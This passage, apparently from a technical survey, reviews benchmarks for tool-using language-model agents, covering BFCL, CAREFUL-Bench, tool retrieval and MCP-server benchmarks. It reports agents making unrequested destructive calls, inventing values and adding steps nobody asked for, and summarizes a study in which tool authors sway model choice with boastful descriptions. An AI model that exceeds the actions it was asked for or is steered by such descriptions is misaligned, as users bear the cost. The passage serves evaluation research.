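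The best models have essentially solved the telecom tasks, so those tasks no longer distinguish between them. The airline tasks leave more room for improvement, but 80% probably understates what current models can do, because OpenRouter runs the test to compare the companies that host models, not to find the most capable model, and GPT-5.1 is about a year old. Some of the remaining failures may also come from errors in the benchmark. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and *τ³-Bench*, from Sierra, the company behind these benchmarks, includes repairs in all three domains. In a comparison with voice agents, Sierra puts text agents that reason at about 85%, but it reports far lower scores in a new banking domain, where the model must first find the relevant documents.

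### Milestones and forbidden events

Comparing final states doesn't show where a model went wrong. When the right outcome is no change, a model that does nothing also gets full marks. Lu and colleagues at Apple therefore also check events during the conversation. Their benchmark, ToolSandbox, has 34 tools and 1,032 scenarios, with GPT-4o playing the user.

In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message, but the phone's cellular service is off. The scenario has four *milestones*, events that must happen:

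- The phone's settings change to show cellular service as on.
- The model searches the contacts for the right person, before or after turning on the service.
- The model calls the messaging tool with the right arguments, after both of these.
- The message database then contains a message to the right number with roughly the right text.

Software scores each milestone from 0 to 1 by how closely an event in the conversation matches it. It looks for the set of matches that follows the required order and has the highest average score. A model can still get full marks if it first tries to send the message, gets an error, turns on the service and tries again.

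A *minefield* is an event that must not happen. In one scenario, the model has a tool that calculates the time between two dates but no way to find out the current date. Any call to that tool would need an invented value, so the call is a minefield. The final score is

score = score_M+ × I(score_M− = 0),

where score_M+ is the average for the milestones, score_M− is the corresponding score for the minefields, and I is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. A single forbidden call can therefore cancel all the credit, as it did when GPT-4 invented the current time.

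Minefields, which check for forbidden calls, are a poor measure of judgement when a model rarely calls tools. In 2024, Mistral 7B scored 76.8 on scenarios with a missing tool and GPT-4o scored only 42.0, although Mistral's overall average was 29.8 and GPT-4o's was 73.0. Mistral rarely made a forbidden call because it rarely called tools at all.

In the scenarios with hidden dependencies, two of the stronger models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, did worse than the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet because they tended to send several calls at once even when one depended on another. For example, turning on cellular service and sending a message at the same time can fail even though both calls are correct.

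Milestones take a lot of work to write, and they can still partly hold the model to a fixed path. A model that got the phone number by asking the user would lose credit if a milestone required searching the contacts. Researchers also need to be careful when they turn partial scores into a success rate. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) counts any score above 0.55 as a success, so a model could miss one of four milestones completely, score 0.75, and still count as successful.

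### Tests for unintended changes

AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether the final database meets several conditions that people wrote for each task. According to *ProST* (2025), it has 750 tasks across simulated versions of nine everyday applications, including Amazon, Gmail and Venmo. The agent writes code that calls the applications' operations, 9.8 times per task on average. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-BENCH*, note that AppWorld's tests also catch unintended changes. For a request to repay a friend, such tests could check that the friend received the money and that nobody else did.

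Handwritten conditions can allow for more than one right outcome, unlike τ-bench's comparison with a single database, but they catch only the kinds of damage that someone thought to test for.

Both methods can miss a change that the agent makes and then reverses, which CAR-bench counts as a failure. Whether this matters depends on the service. Deleting a draft and restoring it may be harmless, but cancelling a flight and rebooking it could cost the customer money.

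### How BFCL checks a conversation

BFCL's checker for multi-turn tasks compares states and examines what the tools returned. The tasks use 200 conversations, each in four versions, and eight simulated services with 128 functions in total. Kovalenko and Redchych read the checker's code and describe how it works.

After each user message, the model can make calls until it writes a reply without one. The checker then runs the model's calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another. The turn passes if it meets two conditions:

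- Every service has the same visible records in both copies.
- Every result that the reference calls returned also appears among the results the model has received so far, in any order.

A turn always fails if the reference includes a call and the model makes none. The second condition means a model can't always skip a lookup, even if it could have made the right change without it.

Extra calls don't lower a model's score if they leave the visible records correct and the model still gets the required results. A model can read the same inbox four times, or delete a file and recreate it, and score the same as one that made only the reference calls. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that an extra call that changes the records can make the model fail a turn it had already solved. The checker also doesn't compare hidden values, such as which folder the file system is currently in, so a move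 to the wrong folder goes undetected unless a later call exposes it.

A model that stops to ask for confirmation fares much worse. If the user tells it to delete a file and it replies, "Are you sure?", the scripted user doesn't answer. The turn fails because the reference includes a call and the model made none. In BFCL's base category, which has no missing values or functions, 322 of the 734 turns need at least one call that deletes something, spends money or has a similarly serious effect. The reference includes no request for confirmation before any of these calls.

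In the categories with a missing function or value, some turns require the model to make no call, but the official check passes any reply without a call, as with BFCL's irrelevance items. Cai and colleagues closed this gap in their steering experiments by having Qwen3-8B judge whether the reply asked for the missing information or explained what the model couldn't do.

### CAREFUL-Bench

Kovalenko and Redchych's CAREFUL-Bench, published in November 2026, keeps BFCL's conversations but adds information about what each function does. BFCL's 128 descriptions explain the arguments and results, but none mentions that a call deletes, sends or pays for something.

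Kovalenko and Redchych ran the functions in BFCL's simulated services and compared the records before and after each call. They used the 800 reference solutions, 4,388 logged conversations with six models, and artificial calls from many starting states. They classed a function as a *write* if any successful call changed something, and as a *read* if none did. They then repeated each artificial write and classed the function as *idempotent* if the second call never changed anything further. Cancelling an order is idempotent, for example, because the second attempt fails harmlessly. They found 79 reads and 49 writes, and 16 of the writes were not idempotent.

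Running a function can't show whether its effect is serious. Kovalenko and Redchych call a write destructive if it can't be undone or reaches someone else, for example by deleting data, moving money or sending a message. They and two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, labelled the functions separately. Agreement among the four on the writes was substantial (Fleiss' kappa 0.75, on the same scale as Cohen's), though they disagreed about cases such as overwriting a file and removing an empty folder. A function counted as destructive if any of the four labelled it so, which gave 24 destructive functions.

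The scorer takes the log of a finished BFCL run and replays the calls one by one, recording the state after each. Because it needs only the log, anyone can rescore an old run without paying for the model again. It uses no model judge. A conversation is successful under the new score if BFCL's checker accepts it and it contains neither of the following:

- *Unrequested destructive calls*: calls to a destructive function that the reference doesn't use in that turn, or more calls to one than the reference makes.
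- *Duplicate writes*: repetitions of a successful write that isn't idempotent, with the same arguments in the same turn, unless the reference repeats it too.

The scorer also reports failed calls, repeated reads and unnecessary steps, but these don't affect success. The table shows both scores for the base category and their averages across all four categories.

| Model | Base, BFCL | Base, new score | Average, BFCL | Average, new score |
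|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0% | 62.5% | 70.1% | 53.6% |
| xLAM-2-3B | 72.5% | 68.5% | 58.1% | 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5% | 69.0% | 64.9% | 59.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0% | 54.5% | 49.1% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0% | 46.5% | 41.4% | 36.1% |
| Hammer2.1-7B | 24.0% | 23.0% | 21.2% | 19.2% |

The leading open model, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, lost 14.5 points in the base category, all because of unrequested destructive calls. Claude Sonnet 5.5 overtook it, but the ranking among the 11 open models barely changed. Llama-xLAM-2-8B lost 22 points in conversations with a missing function, where models often used a destructive function instead.

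The 14.5 points correspond to 29 conversations. BFCL's checker had accepted all of them, so the visible records were correct at the end of each turn. Llama-xLAM-2-8B's extra calls must therefore have failed, harmlessly repeated something, cancelled each other out, or had effects that the simulation doesn't include. This makes the new score better evidence of careless behaviour than of actual harm. With real services, the same behaviour could be much more harmful, for example if a message goes out twice.

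Unnecessary steps also cost money, since each one resends the whole conversation. In the base category, steps with only extra calls accounted for 2% to 28% of the input tokens for most models. For Llama-xLAM-2-8B, these steps used about 7,400 input tokens per conversation.

Kovalenko and Redchych then tested whether labeling functions by their effects improves models' behavior. The Model Context Protocol lets a server mark a tool as read-only, destructive or idempotent, so they added these labels to the function descriptions for eight models. Accuracy changed by at most 1.9 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The number of unrequested destructive calls fell slightly for three models and rose for five. The labels came without any instruction to use them, so they might still help alongside a rule such as "ask before any destructive call".

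### A user who answers

To stop penalising models for asking questions, Kovalenko and Redchych also added a user who can reply. When the model asks a question instead of making a call, software compares the question with the reference for that turn. If the model proposes a destructive action that is in the reference, the user says yes. If it proposes only destructive actions that are not in the reference, the user says no and repeats the request. If it asks only for clarification, the user repeats the request. The user answers at most twice per turn, and never when the reference contains no call.

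Claude Haiku 5.5 benefited most, with its average BFCL score rising from 49.1% to 53.5%. The improvement was concentrated in the 101 conversations in which the user answered. It succeeded in 29 of these, compared with 11 when the same conversations were run without answers. Three models that rarely asked anything gained almost nothing. Qwen3-8B asked often, but its score stayed about the same. The user said yes to it 38 times, and after 15 of those it made no call.

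Even when the user could answer, the models almost never asked for permission. Of the 800 conversations, 712 need at least one destructive call. Claude Haiku 5.5 completed six of these while getting confirmation for every destructive call and making none that the user hadn't requested. Llama-xLAM-2-8B did this in one, and the other six models that ran all 712 did it in none. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which ran only the base category, did it in none of its 178. BFCL's ordinary checker passed the same models on as many as 496 of the 712.

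This result is less alarming than it sounds because nobody had told the models to ask for confirmation, and the user had usually just requested the action, so a further question might only have been a nuisance. CAREFUL-Bench shows that these models rarely seek permission on their own initiative, but not how they would behave under a policy that requires it. τ-bench has such a policy but doesn't check whether the models ask for confirmation.

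The simulation also limits what CAREFUL-Bench can measure. Placing an order in BFCL's trading service doesn't reduce the account balance, and contacting customer support changes nothing, so such calls can count as serious only under the human and model labels. The scripted user checks which function the model proposes but not its arguments, so it would approve deleting the wrong file. Claude Haiku 5.5 made between 70 and 201 unrequested destructive calls across the four categories, depending on whose labels are used. Llama-xLAM-2-8B's loss in the base category is 14.0 to 14.5 points under every set of labels.

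The most important limitation is the narrow range of models. The 11 open models have at most 8 billion parameters, and a budget of $100 allowed only two commercial models. Only one of those two, Claude Haiku 5.5, ran under every condition. Larger models may ask for permission more often or make fewer unrequested calls. Kovalenko and Redchych estimate that one standard run would cost $87 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $193 with Claude Fable 5.1, so another group could test these models fairly cheaply.

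## Finding the right tool in a large catalogue

The Boston customer's assistant had four tools, so the harness could show the model all of them. An assistant that works across a company's email, files, calendars and customer records may have thousands. The harness then has to search the catalogue for the few tools worth showing, a step called tool retrieval. If the search misses a tool, the model usually can't call it, however good it is at writing calls.

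### Why the model can't see every tool

The catalogue may be too long for a model to read at once. Arcade, a company that connects agents to business software, offers about 8,200 tools. *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (Partee, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) reports that the definitions of these tools total 1.76 million tokens, more than fits in the context window of any model tested.

Even much smaller sets are expensive, because the harness resends the tool definitions with every request. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that the definitions of 58 tools from five MCP servers take up about 55,000 tokens before the user has typed anything. Providers charge less for text repeated across requests, so the cost rises by less than the token count suggests.

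Models also confuse similar tools, and Anthropic gives the example of notification-send-user and notification-send-channel. It warns in its documentation that models choose less accurately with more than 30 to 50 tools loaded.

### How retrieval works

*Keyword search* scores each tool by the words its description shares with the request. The standard formula, BM25, gives more weight to rare words and adjusts for description length. Keyword search easily matches "change my flight" to a tool called change_flight, but it can miss that tool when the request is "get me home a day later", because the two share no useful words.

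*Embedding search* compares meanings instead. A small model turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Software does this once for the whole catalogue. When a request arrives, it computes the request's vector q and ranks each tool by the similarity of its vector d:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

This can match too loosely, since changing a flight and cancelling one are close in meaning.

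*Reranking* uses a second model that reads the request together with one tool description at a time and scores each pair. This takes too long for thousands of tools, so the model only reorders the top candidates from the first search. It can't recover a tool that the first search missed. Arcade's system combines keyword and embedding search, then reranks the results, and the ranking typically takes 131 milliseconds.

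Finally, the harness can let the model *search as it works* by giving it a search tool. The model writes its own queries and can search again when it learns something new. In *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026), for example, an agent with a pool of 1,897 tools can search for another tool when a call fails because a required input is missing.

### Recall and completeness

Let R be the set of tools that a request needs and L the first k tools that the search returns. Then

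recall@k = |R ∩ L| / |R|

is the share of the needed tools that the search found. Completeness@k is stricter. It is 1 if L contains every tool in R and 0 otherwise. Researchers average both over many requests.

Suppose the customer doesn't have the booking number and writes, "Please move my flight home from Friday to Saturday morning." The model needs three tools, to list the customer's bookings, search for flights and change a flight. The search returns these five:

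1. change_flight
2. search_flights
3. cancel_flight
4. get_flight_status
5. change_seat

Recall@5 is 2/3, or 67%, but Completeness@5 is 0 because list_bookings is missing. The task fails because change_flight requires a booking number that only list_bookings can supply. The search missed list_bookings because the request doesn't mention listing anything. A retriever with this result on every request would average 67% recall, even though every task would fail.

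Such dependencies are common. In the toolkits that Arcade has optimised for agents, 504 of 1,181 tools need an identifier that only an earlier call can return.

Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, used 60 AppWorld tasks to test how much a missing tool matters. An agent that could use only the 16 tools a retriever had found succeeded on all 21 tasks where those tools included every one it needed, and on 2 of the 39 where at least one was missing. When Zhang gave the agent exactly the tools it needed, it succeeded on 26 of those 39, so although these tasks may have been harder, difficulty can't be the main reason it failed without the missing tools.

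### From ToolBench to ToolRet

ToolBench made retrieval a regular part of tool-use research in 2023. Qin and colleagues trained its retriever, an embedding model, on ToolBench's own requests, and *ToolWeaver* (2026) still uses this retriever as a baseline. But ToolBench also supplied a short list of about ten suitable tools for each task, so researchers could skip the search. In *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced these lists with the results of a general embedding model, and GPT-3.5's success rate on one group of tasks fell by 11.4 points, to 50.6%.

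Shi, Wang and colleagues built ToolRet, a benchmark that tests only the search for tools. It combines more than 30 datasets and contains 7,615 requests and 43,215 tools. General-purpose retrievers did badly. The best embedding model, NV-Embed-v1, found every needed tool in its top ten for only 32% of requests. Reranking its results with the best reranker raised that share to 34%, but several other rerankers lowered it. ColBERT, which does well at ordinary document search, ranked tools less accurately than BM25. The researchers point out that requests share few words with the descriptions of the tools they need, and that the retrievers had learned to find documents about a topic rather than tools that can do a job.

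Scores rose when each request came with an extra instruction describing the kind of tool to look for. But GPT-4o wrote these instructions with knowledge of the right tools, so they contained hints that a real user wouldn't provide.

Scores on ToolRet are low partly because its answer key omits some valid tools. For example, five tools in the catalogue can answer a request for historical events on a particular date, but the key lists only one. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to find such equivalents for 7,360 of the requests in *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated*. About 68% of the individual steps had at least one equivalent, and a request had 5.3 valid sets of tools on average.

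Shi, Wang and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that a retriever should find the most suitable tool, such as a search engine with a language filter for a request about Chinese news. That is reasonable when the tools differ in a way that matters to the request, but not when five tools all return the day's historical events. Zhu and colleagues also found that agents did slightly better on ToolBench with the equivalent tools than with the official ones, so many of the equivalents must work in practice. However, they didn't run each tool to confirm that it was equivalent, so their corrected scores may be somewhat too high.

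With the wider answer key and fuller tool descriptions, the best retriever they tested had a completeness of about 54%, averaged over ToolRet's three categories. Other researchers had trained this model for tool retrieval. The correction also cut the apparent benefit of that training almost in half, from 7.2 points to 3.8 on a measure of ranking quality. The model had evidently learned, in part, which of several equivalent tools the original answer key listed.

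Even 54% overstates how well retrieval works for tasks that need several tools, because more than half of ToolRet's requests need only one. Zhang searched only the collection each request came from, which is easier than searching the whole catalogue. A standard embedding model found every required tool for 67% of requests that needed one tool, 43% of those that needed two, 17% of those that needed three and 13% of those that needed more.

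### Retrieving whole sets

One way to find several tools is to plan before searching. In *Plan or Retrieve First?*, Zhang, Surana and colleagues (2026) at Apple had a model describe hypothetical tools for each request, then used the descriptions to search nearly 47,000 ToolBench operations. Recall@5 rose from 14% to 19% for requests that needed several tools from one category. It fell from 37% to 29% for requests that needed only one tool, often because the user had named the service and the model's description left the name out. Given a request for programming memes from Reddit, for example, the model described a generic Reddit client.

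The planning call roughly doubles token use. A developer could get the same 19% by searching with the user's own words and showing the model ten tools instead of five.

Zhang compared a wider range of methods on 345 AppWorld requests and 103 MCP-Bench tasks. The AppWorld requests need a median of six tools, and MCP-Bench uses tools from real MCP servers. Graph-of-Skills follows links between tools when one produces what the other needs. In AnyTool, language models browse the catalogue by category. COLT learns from example requests which tools belong together. The table shows how often each method's top 16 tools included every tool needed.

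| Method | AppWorld | MCP-Bench | Model calls per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0% | 12.6% | 0 |
| Embedding search (e5) | 6.4% | 33.0% | 0 |
| Splitting the request, then embedding search | 3.5% | 35.9% | 1 |
| Graph-of-Skills | 9.6% | 24.3% | 0 |
| AnyTool | 30.1% | 39.8% | 31–38 |
| COLT | 32.8% | 58.3% | 0 |

The two best methods are AnyTool and COLT. AnyTool takes about five minutes per request, which is far too long for a customer in a chat. COLT is fast, but it needs example requests with known answers for the same catalogue. Fewer than 100 examples were enough for training here, and a company could plausibly collect that many from its own logs.

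They also miss different tools. AnyTool usually finds the tool the request asks for but stops before finding the tools that supply its inputs, as in the example with the missing booking number. Most of the tools COLT misses are ranked between 17th and 50th, so showing the model more tools would help. Zhang used small embedding models and a single language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, for every step that needed one. Stronger models might do better, especially with AnyTool.

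### Commercial tool search

Anthropic introduced its tool search in November 2025. The developer marks most tools as deferred, so Claude's context initially contains little more than a search tool of about 500 tokens. When Claude needs another tool, it searches names and descriptions by keyword or text pattern, and the software adds the definitions of the best matches to the conversation. A search loads up to five tools by default, and the catalogue can hold up to 10,000. Each search adds a round trip.

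OpenAI added a similar feature with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI's *Tool search* advises developers to sort tools into groups of fewer than ten. The model starts with the name and description of each group and loads a group's tools when it needs them.

Anthropic says that its tool search feature cut token use by 85% and raised accuracy in internal tests from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. OpenAI reported 47% fewer tokens at the same accuracy on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers, according to VentureBeat. These tests differ, but the results suggest that newer models gain less accuracy from a shorter tool list because they make fewer mistakes with a long one. The token savings are more consistent than the accuracy gains.

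In a test by Arcade, which sells a competing product, Anthropic's tool search found the right tool only about 60% of the time. In Arcade's evaluation of its own system on ToolRet, Partee and colleagues report that the system ranked every needed tool in its top ten results for 45.2% of requests, compared with 28.8% for BM25.

They also compared the cost of running the same office tasks with a fixed list of 100 tools and with search over those tools. With Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, search reduced input tokens by 17% but cost by only 5.5%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The agent completed 276 of 327 tasks with search and 273 without. With Claude Code, cost fell by 22%, but the version with search also kept long tool results out of the conversation, so the saving can't be attributed to search alone.

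Whether tool search reduced input depended on how often the agent searched. Codex typically used 28% less input when it searched once and 32% more when it searched three times. Partee and colleagues estimate that a fixed list is cheaper when there are fewer than about 25 tools.

The first search found every tool needed in 304 of the 327 Codex sessions. That is far better than any ToolRet result, but the catalogue had only 100 tools, so it is weak evidence of how the system would do with all 8,200. Partee and colleagues blame the ranking for only one of the 24 tools that the first searches missed. More often, the model hadn't searched for what it needed.

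### τ-Knowledge

In ToolRet, a search succeeds if it returns the right tools. A support agent at a bank also has to find the rules for using those tools, often while the customer adds new facts. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) extends τ-bench with a simulated bank to test this. The bank has 698 documents covering its products, fees and internal procedures, totalling about 195,000 tokens.

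The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, each as a name and a list of arguments in the middle of a procedure. To use one, the agent has to find the document that describes it and pass the tool's name and arguments to a general calling tool. The 97 tasks need an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls each. As in τ-bench, software checks the database at the end of each task.

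In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise their credit limit. The bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is pending, so an agent that handles the requests in the order given can fail. In another task, a customer has lost a wallet and asks the agent to freeze a card, but the card's rules and recent transactions require the agent to cancel it instead.

Shi, Zytek and colleagues had the agents search using BM25, one of two embedding models, or a terminal in which they could explore the documents as files. In another condition, the researchers gave the agents the necessary documents directly. The table shows pass^1, the average success rate on a single attempt. The embedding column shows each agent's result with the better of the two embedding models.

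| Model | BM25 | Embedding search | Terminal | Documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 24.5% | 24.7% | 25.5% | 32.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.8% | 19.6% | 24.7% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.8% | 17.8% | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.6% | 18.6% | 20.6% | 36.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.7% | 12.9% | 15.7% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 9.5% | 12.4% | 11.6% | 15.7% |

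The best model at launch in March 2026 succeeded on 25.5% of attempts. Every model did better when given the documents, but the best one still failed 60% of the time, so applying the right information was harder than finding it.

Models did worse with all 698 documents in the prompt than when they could search. None scored above about 12% with the full set, even though the documents fit in the context window. The average score was about 2% with no documents.

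How well a search engine worked also depended on the model using it. With the same embedding search, Claude Opus 4.5 found 57% of the necessary documents, while GPT-5.2 without reasoning found 28%. Claude Opus 4.5 made 8.7 searches per task and GPT-5.2 with high reasoning made 18.5, so a high number of searches doesn't show that a model searches well.

Language models sorted the failures by cause, so the percentages are approximate. About 23% involved poor searching or unjustified assumptions. For example, when a customer asked which account had the best referral bonus, many agents considered only credit cards. Another 14.5% involved products that affect each other's terms, and about 4% came from accepting a customer's claim without checking it, such as a claim that the bank had approved a dispute that was still under review. Reviewers found serious errors by the simulated customer in only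 4 of 194 conversations.

Scores have since risen. In an update, Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* reports 37.4% for GPT-5.5, which could choose among keyword search, embedding search and a terminal. Its chance of succeeding on all four attempts was 20.6%, up from 9.3% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5 scored higher when it had to find the documents itself than GPT-5.2 did when given them, which suggests that it is better at applying the rules as well as finding them. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so 37.4% is probably no longer the best possible score.

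Sierra also compared thousands of conversations to see what strong agents do differently. Strong agents search again when the conversation changes, for example when the customer mentions a medical emergency that may fall under a different procedure, while weak agents search once at the start. Strong agents also write more precise queries. GPT-5.5 made 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2. Finally, strong agents stop when the job is done, while weaker ones add steps that nobody asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card.

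## Choosing among unfamiliar and changing tools

In closed selection, as with the airline's assistant, the developer picks and describes a short list of distinct tools and controls when they change. If the Boston customer instead used a general assistant connected to public MCP servers, several servers might offer a tool called search_flights. One might have only a vague one-line description, and another might disappear next month. Choosing among many overlapping tools from strangers, who can change or withdraw them at any time, is called open-world tool selection.

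Poor descriptions are common when the set of tools is open. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Hasan and colleagues that found at least one sign of poor quality in 97% of MCP tool descriptions. Even if a search returns the right tool, its description may give the model little basis for choosing it.

### When only the description differs

A model never sees a tool's code, so whoever writes the tool's description can influence whether the model chooses it. To measure this influence, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, took BFCL items that offer one function, added a copy of that function, and edited the copy's description. They counted a tool as correctly used if the model called it with the right arguments and never with wrong ones.

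The order of the tools strongly affected which one a model used. Given two identical tools with identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first in 80.2% of tests and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never correctly used the second. Faghih and colleagues therefore ran every later test in both orders. The table gives each model's rate of correct use for the edited tool first, then for the original.

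| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the tool the most effective one and urges its use whenever possible | 78.3% / 10.5% | 66.9% / 8.5% |
| Claims active maintenance | 79.7% / 18.6% | 47.7% / 27.1% |
| Adds "Trusted by OpenAI" | 55.2% / 42.2% | 39.0% / 36.8% |
| Adds a usage example | 47.3% / 41.9% | 46.7% / 29.3% |
| Makes the description longer | 49.4% / 37.4% | 38.2% / 38.0% |
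| Combines all of these with a claim of 100,000 users | 75.6% / 6.2% | 69.6% / 6.2% |

The boast in the first row says nothing about what the tool does, yet models used the edited tool more than seven times as often as an identical one without the boast. Reasoning does not prevent this, as the reasoning model o4-mini used the edited tool in 87.2% of tests and the original in none. Some sensitivity to descriptions is useful, since a usage example can help a model write a correct call.

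The edits hardly changed how often the models got a call right, because both tools did the same thing. With real services, the choice could affect the price the customer pays. Faghih and colleagues didn't test a boastful tool that was also worse than its rival, so their results don't show how much harm the edits can do. A model may also use both tools, which would leave a customer with two tickets if each tool booked a flight. In the test with identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 must have used both about 13% of the time, because its rates for the two tools add up to 93.8% but it used at least one correctly in only 81.0% of tests.

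Faghih and colleagues doubt that making models less sensitive to wording will be enough, since nothing guarantees that a tool's description matches what it does. They suggest also giving models a record of how each tool has behaved for other agents. A developer can already avoid much of the problem by connecting only one of several equivalent servers.

### Benchmarks built on MCP servers

MCP gave researchers a large supply of real tools with a common interface, which they have used to build more than a dozen benchmarks. The table compares *MCP-Universe* (2025), *MCP-Bench* (2025), *LiveMCPBench* (2025), *MCPMark* (2025) and *MCP-Atlas* (2026). The figures for MCP-Universe and MCPMark come from *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026).

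| Benchmark | Size | What it holds fixed | How it grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MCP-Universe* | 231 tasks in 6 domains | The tasks, but not always the right answers | Software checks the result, using current data where the answer changes |
| *MCP-Bench* | 104 tasks, 28 servers, 250 tools | The tasks and servers, but not the live data | Rules and a model judge |
| *LiveMCPBench* | 95 tasks, 70 servers, 527 tools | The tasks and a packaged copy of the tools | A model judge |
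| *MCPMark* | About 16 turns per task | The server for each group of tasks, such as a browser or a database | Success on one attempt, and on any or all of four |
| *MCP-Atlas* | 1,000 tasks, 36 servers, 220 tools | The tasks and the planted distractors | Partial credit for claims in the answer |

In September 2025, GPT-5 succeeded on 42% of attempts at one group of MCPMark tasks, and o3 succeeded on 24%. Newer models probably score higher than both.

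MCP-Bench shows how much depends on the grading. Its requests are deliberately vague, and many need tools from two or three servers. The score combines six qualities in three pairs:

- *Task completion*: whether the agent did what the user wanted, and whether tool results support its claims.
- *Tool selection*: whether it chose suitable tools and gave them the right arguments.
- *Planning*: whether it made dependent calls in the right order and independent ones in parallel.

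The overall score is the average of the three pairs, so doing what the user wanted counts for only a sixth of it. In *MCP-Cosmos*, Ganapavarapu and Patel (2026) ran GPT-OSS-120B on 24 of the tasks. In an ordinary loop of reasoning and tool calls, the agent scored 36.1% overall. When it first rehearsed its calls with a language model that imitated the tools, then carried out the best plan with the real tools, its overall score rose to 44.8%. But its score for doing what the user wanted fell from 46.8% to 32.8%, so most users would probably prefer the agent without rehearsal.

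### Live servers or repeatable results

Live servers make a test realistic but hard to repeat. Two models tested a week apart may receive different data, and an outage can look like a model's mistake. Kamiński and colleagues measured this by repeating 246 recorded chains of calls on live servers. Of the 938 calls that completed, only 33% returned the same result as before. Almost all the others succeeded but returned a different result. 0.4% failed because of an identifiable change to the tool or its data, though another 320 calls failed for unknown reasons.

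A fixed answer key would therefore go out of date without any error message, and more so for some tools than others. Results stayed the same for 90% of calls to tools for software developers, but for only 19% of calls to science and health servers.

One solution is to run copies of the servers locally. LiveMCPBench started from 5,588 server configurations and excluded those that need an access key, which helped reduce the collection to 70 servers. *MCPAgentBench* (2025) likewise runs 141 servers locally. Running servers locally makes results repeatable but tends to leave out services that require an account, which businesses often depend on. MCP-Universe keeps the live data and finds the current answer at grading time, which works only for questions whose answers software can look up. A third solution is to record what live servers return and replay it.

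### DynamicMCPBench

Kamiński and colleagues took this third approach in July 2026. Their software creates tasks from any set of MCP servers in four steps:

1. A language model reads the servers' tool descriptions and writes a realistic goal.
2. An agent pursues the goal on the live servers while the software records its calls and their results.
3. If the agent succeeds, a model from a different family writes a user request and lists the effects that a solution must produce.
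4. Software checks the recorded run against this list and discards the task if the run lacks any of the effects.

An effect can be a successful call to any of several interchangeable tools or a particular value in the output. A task can also have forbidden actions, like ToolSandbox's minefields. Effects must occur in a fixed order only where one depends on another.

In one task, the user wants to compare the financial health and recent performance of Apple, Microsoft and Google. The agent can get a year of prices from either of two tools. It must also fetch yearly balance sheets and income statements, although the request mentions only "financial health", quarterly earnings and prices. An agent that judged the companies' health in another reasonable way would fail. Kamiński and colleagues say they never grade the final answer, but this task also requires the agent's last message to contain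 certain words, including "balance sheet".

One evaluation tested 24 models on 750 tasks from 121 servers and counted a task as solved only if all three attempts succeeded. Qwen3.7 Max solved 51.2%, GLM-5.1 50.3%, the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B 48.5%, Claude Haiku 4.5 41.1% and GPT-5.4-mini 25.7%. The test didn't include the largest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. GLM-5.1's second place is doubtful because it solved 71.9% of the tasks that its own model family had helped write and 46.4% of the rest. The average success rate across all models fell from 39% on tasks with one or two dependent calls to 13% on those with five or more.

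The scores are probably much too low. People who reviewed Qwen3.6-35B's results would have passed 230 of the 461 that the software failed, but they rejected only 26 of the 514 that it passed. One reason is that the replay has no recorded result for a call that the original agent never made, so an agent that makes such a call gets an error even if the call is sensible. Another is that 104 of the 750 tasks require something that their recorded solution didn't do, because the software created those tasks before the check in step 4 existed.

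### Finding a tool costs more than choosing one

In the main test, each model saw every tool it needed plus eight distractors, four of which shared a needed tool's name but belonged to another server. Models called the right tool on the wrong server in only 0.2% of runs. Using distractors with very similar descriptions made almost no difference. These results are consistent with those of Faghih and colleagues, whose two tools were equally correct. Models seem to choose well when one tool fits the request better, but to be easily swayed otherwise.

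Kamiński and colleagues then took 150 of the tasks and no longer guaranteed that the model could see the tools it needed. In most conditions, an embedding search chose which tools to show from a catalogue of 1,168. The table shows success on a single attempt, and its last column shows for how many tasks the model could see every necessary tool or an accepted equivalent.

| Tools shown | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | MiniMax M3 | Qwen | Tasks with all tools in view |
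|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list with the needed tools | 37.3% | 42.7% | 44.0% | 54.0% | 100% |
| Top 4 from search | 16.7% | 21.3% | 18.0% | 22.7% | 36.7% |
| Top 8 from search | 21.3% | 24.7% | 24.0% | 30.7% | 48.0% |
| Top 32 from search | 28.7% | 34.7% | 36.7% | 40.0% | 75.3% |
| All 1,168 | – | – | 36.0% | – | 100% |

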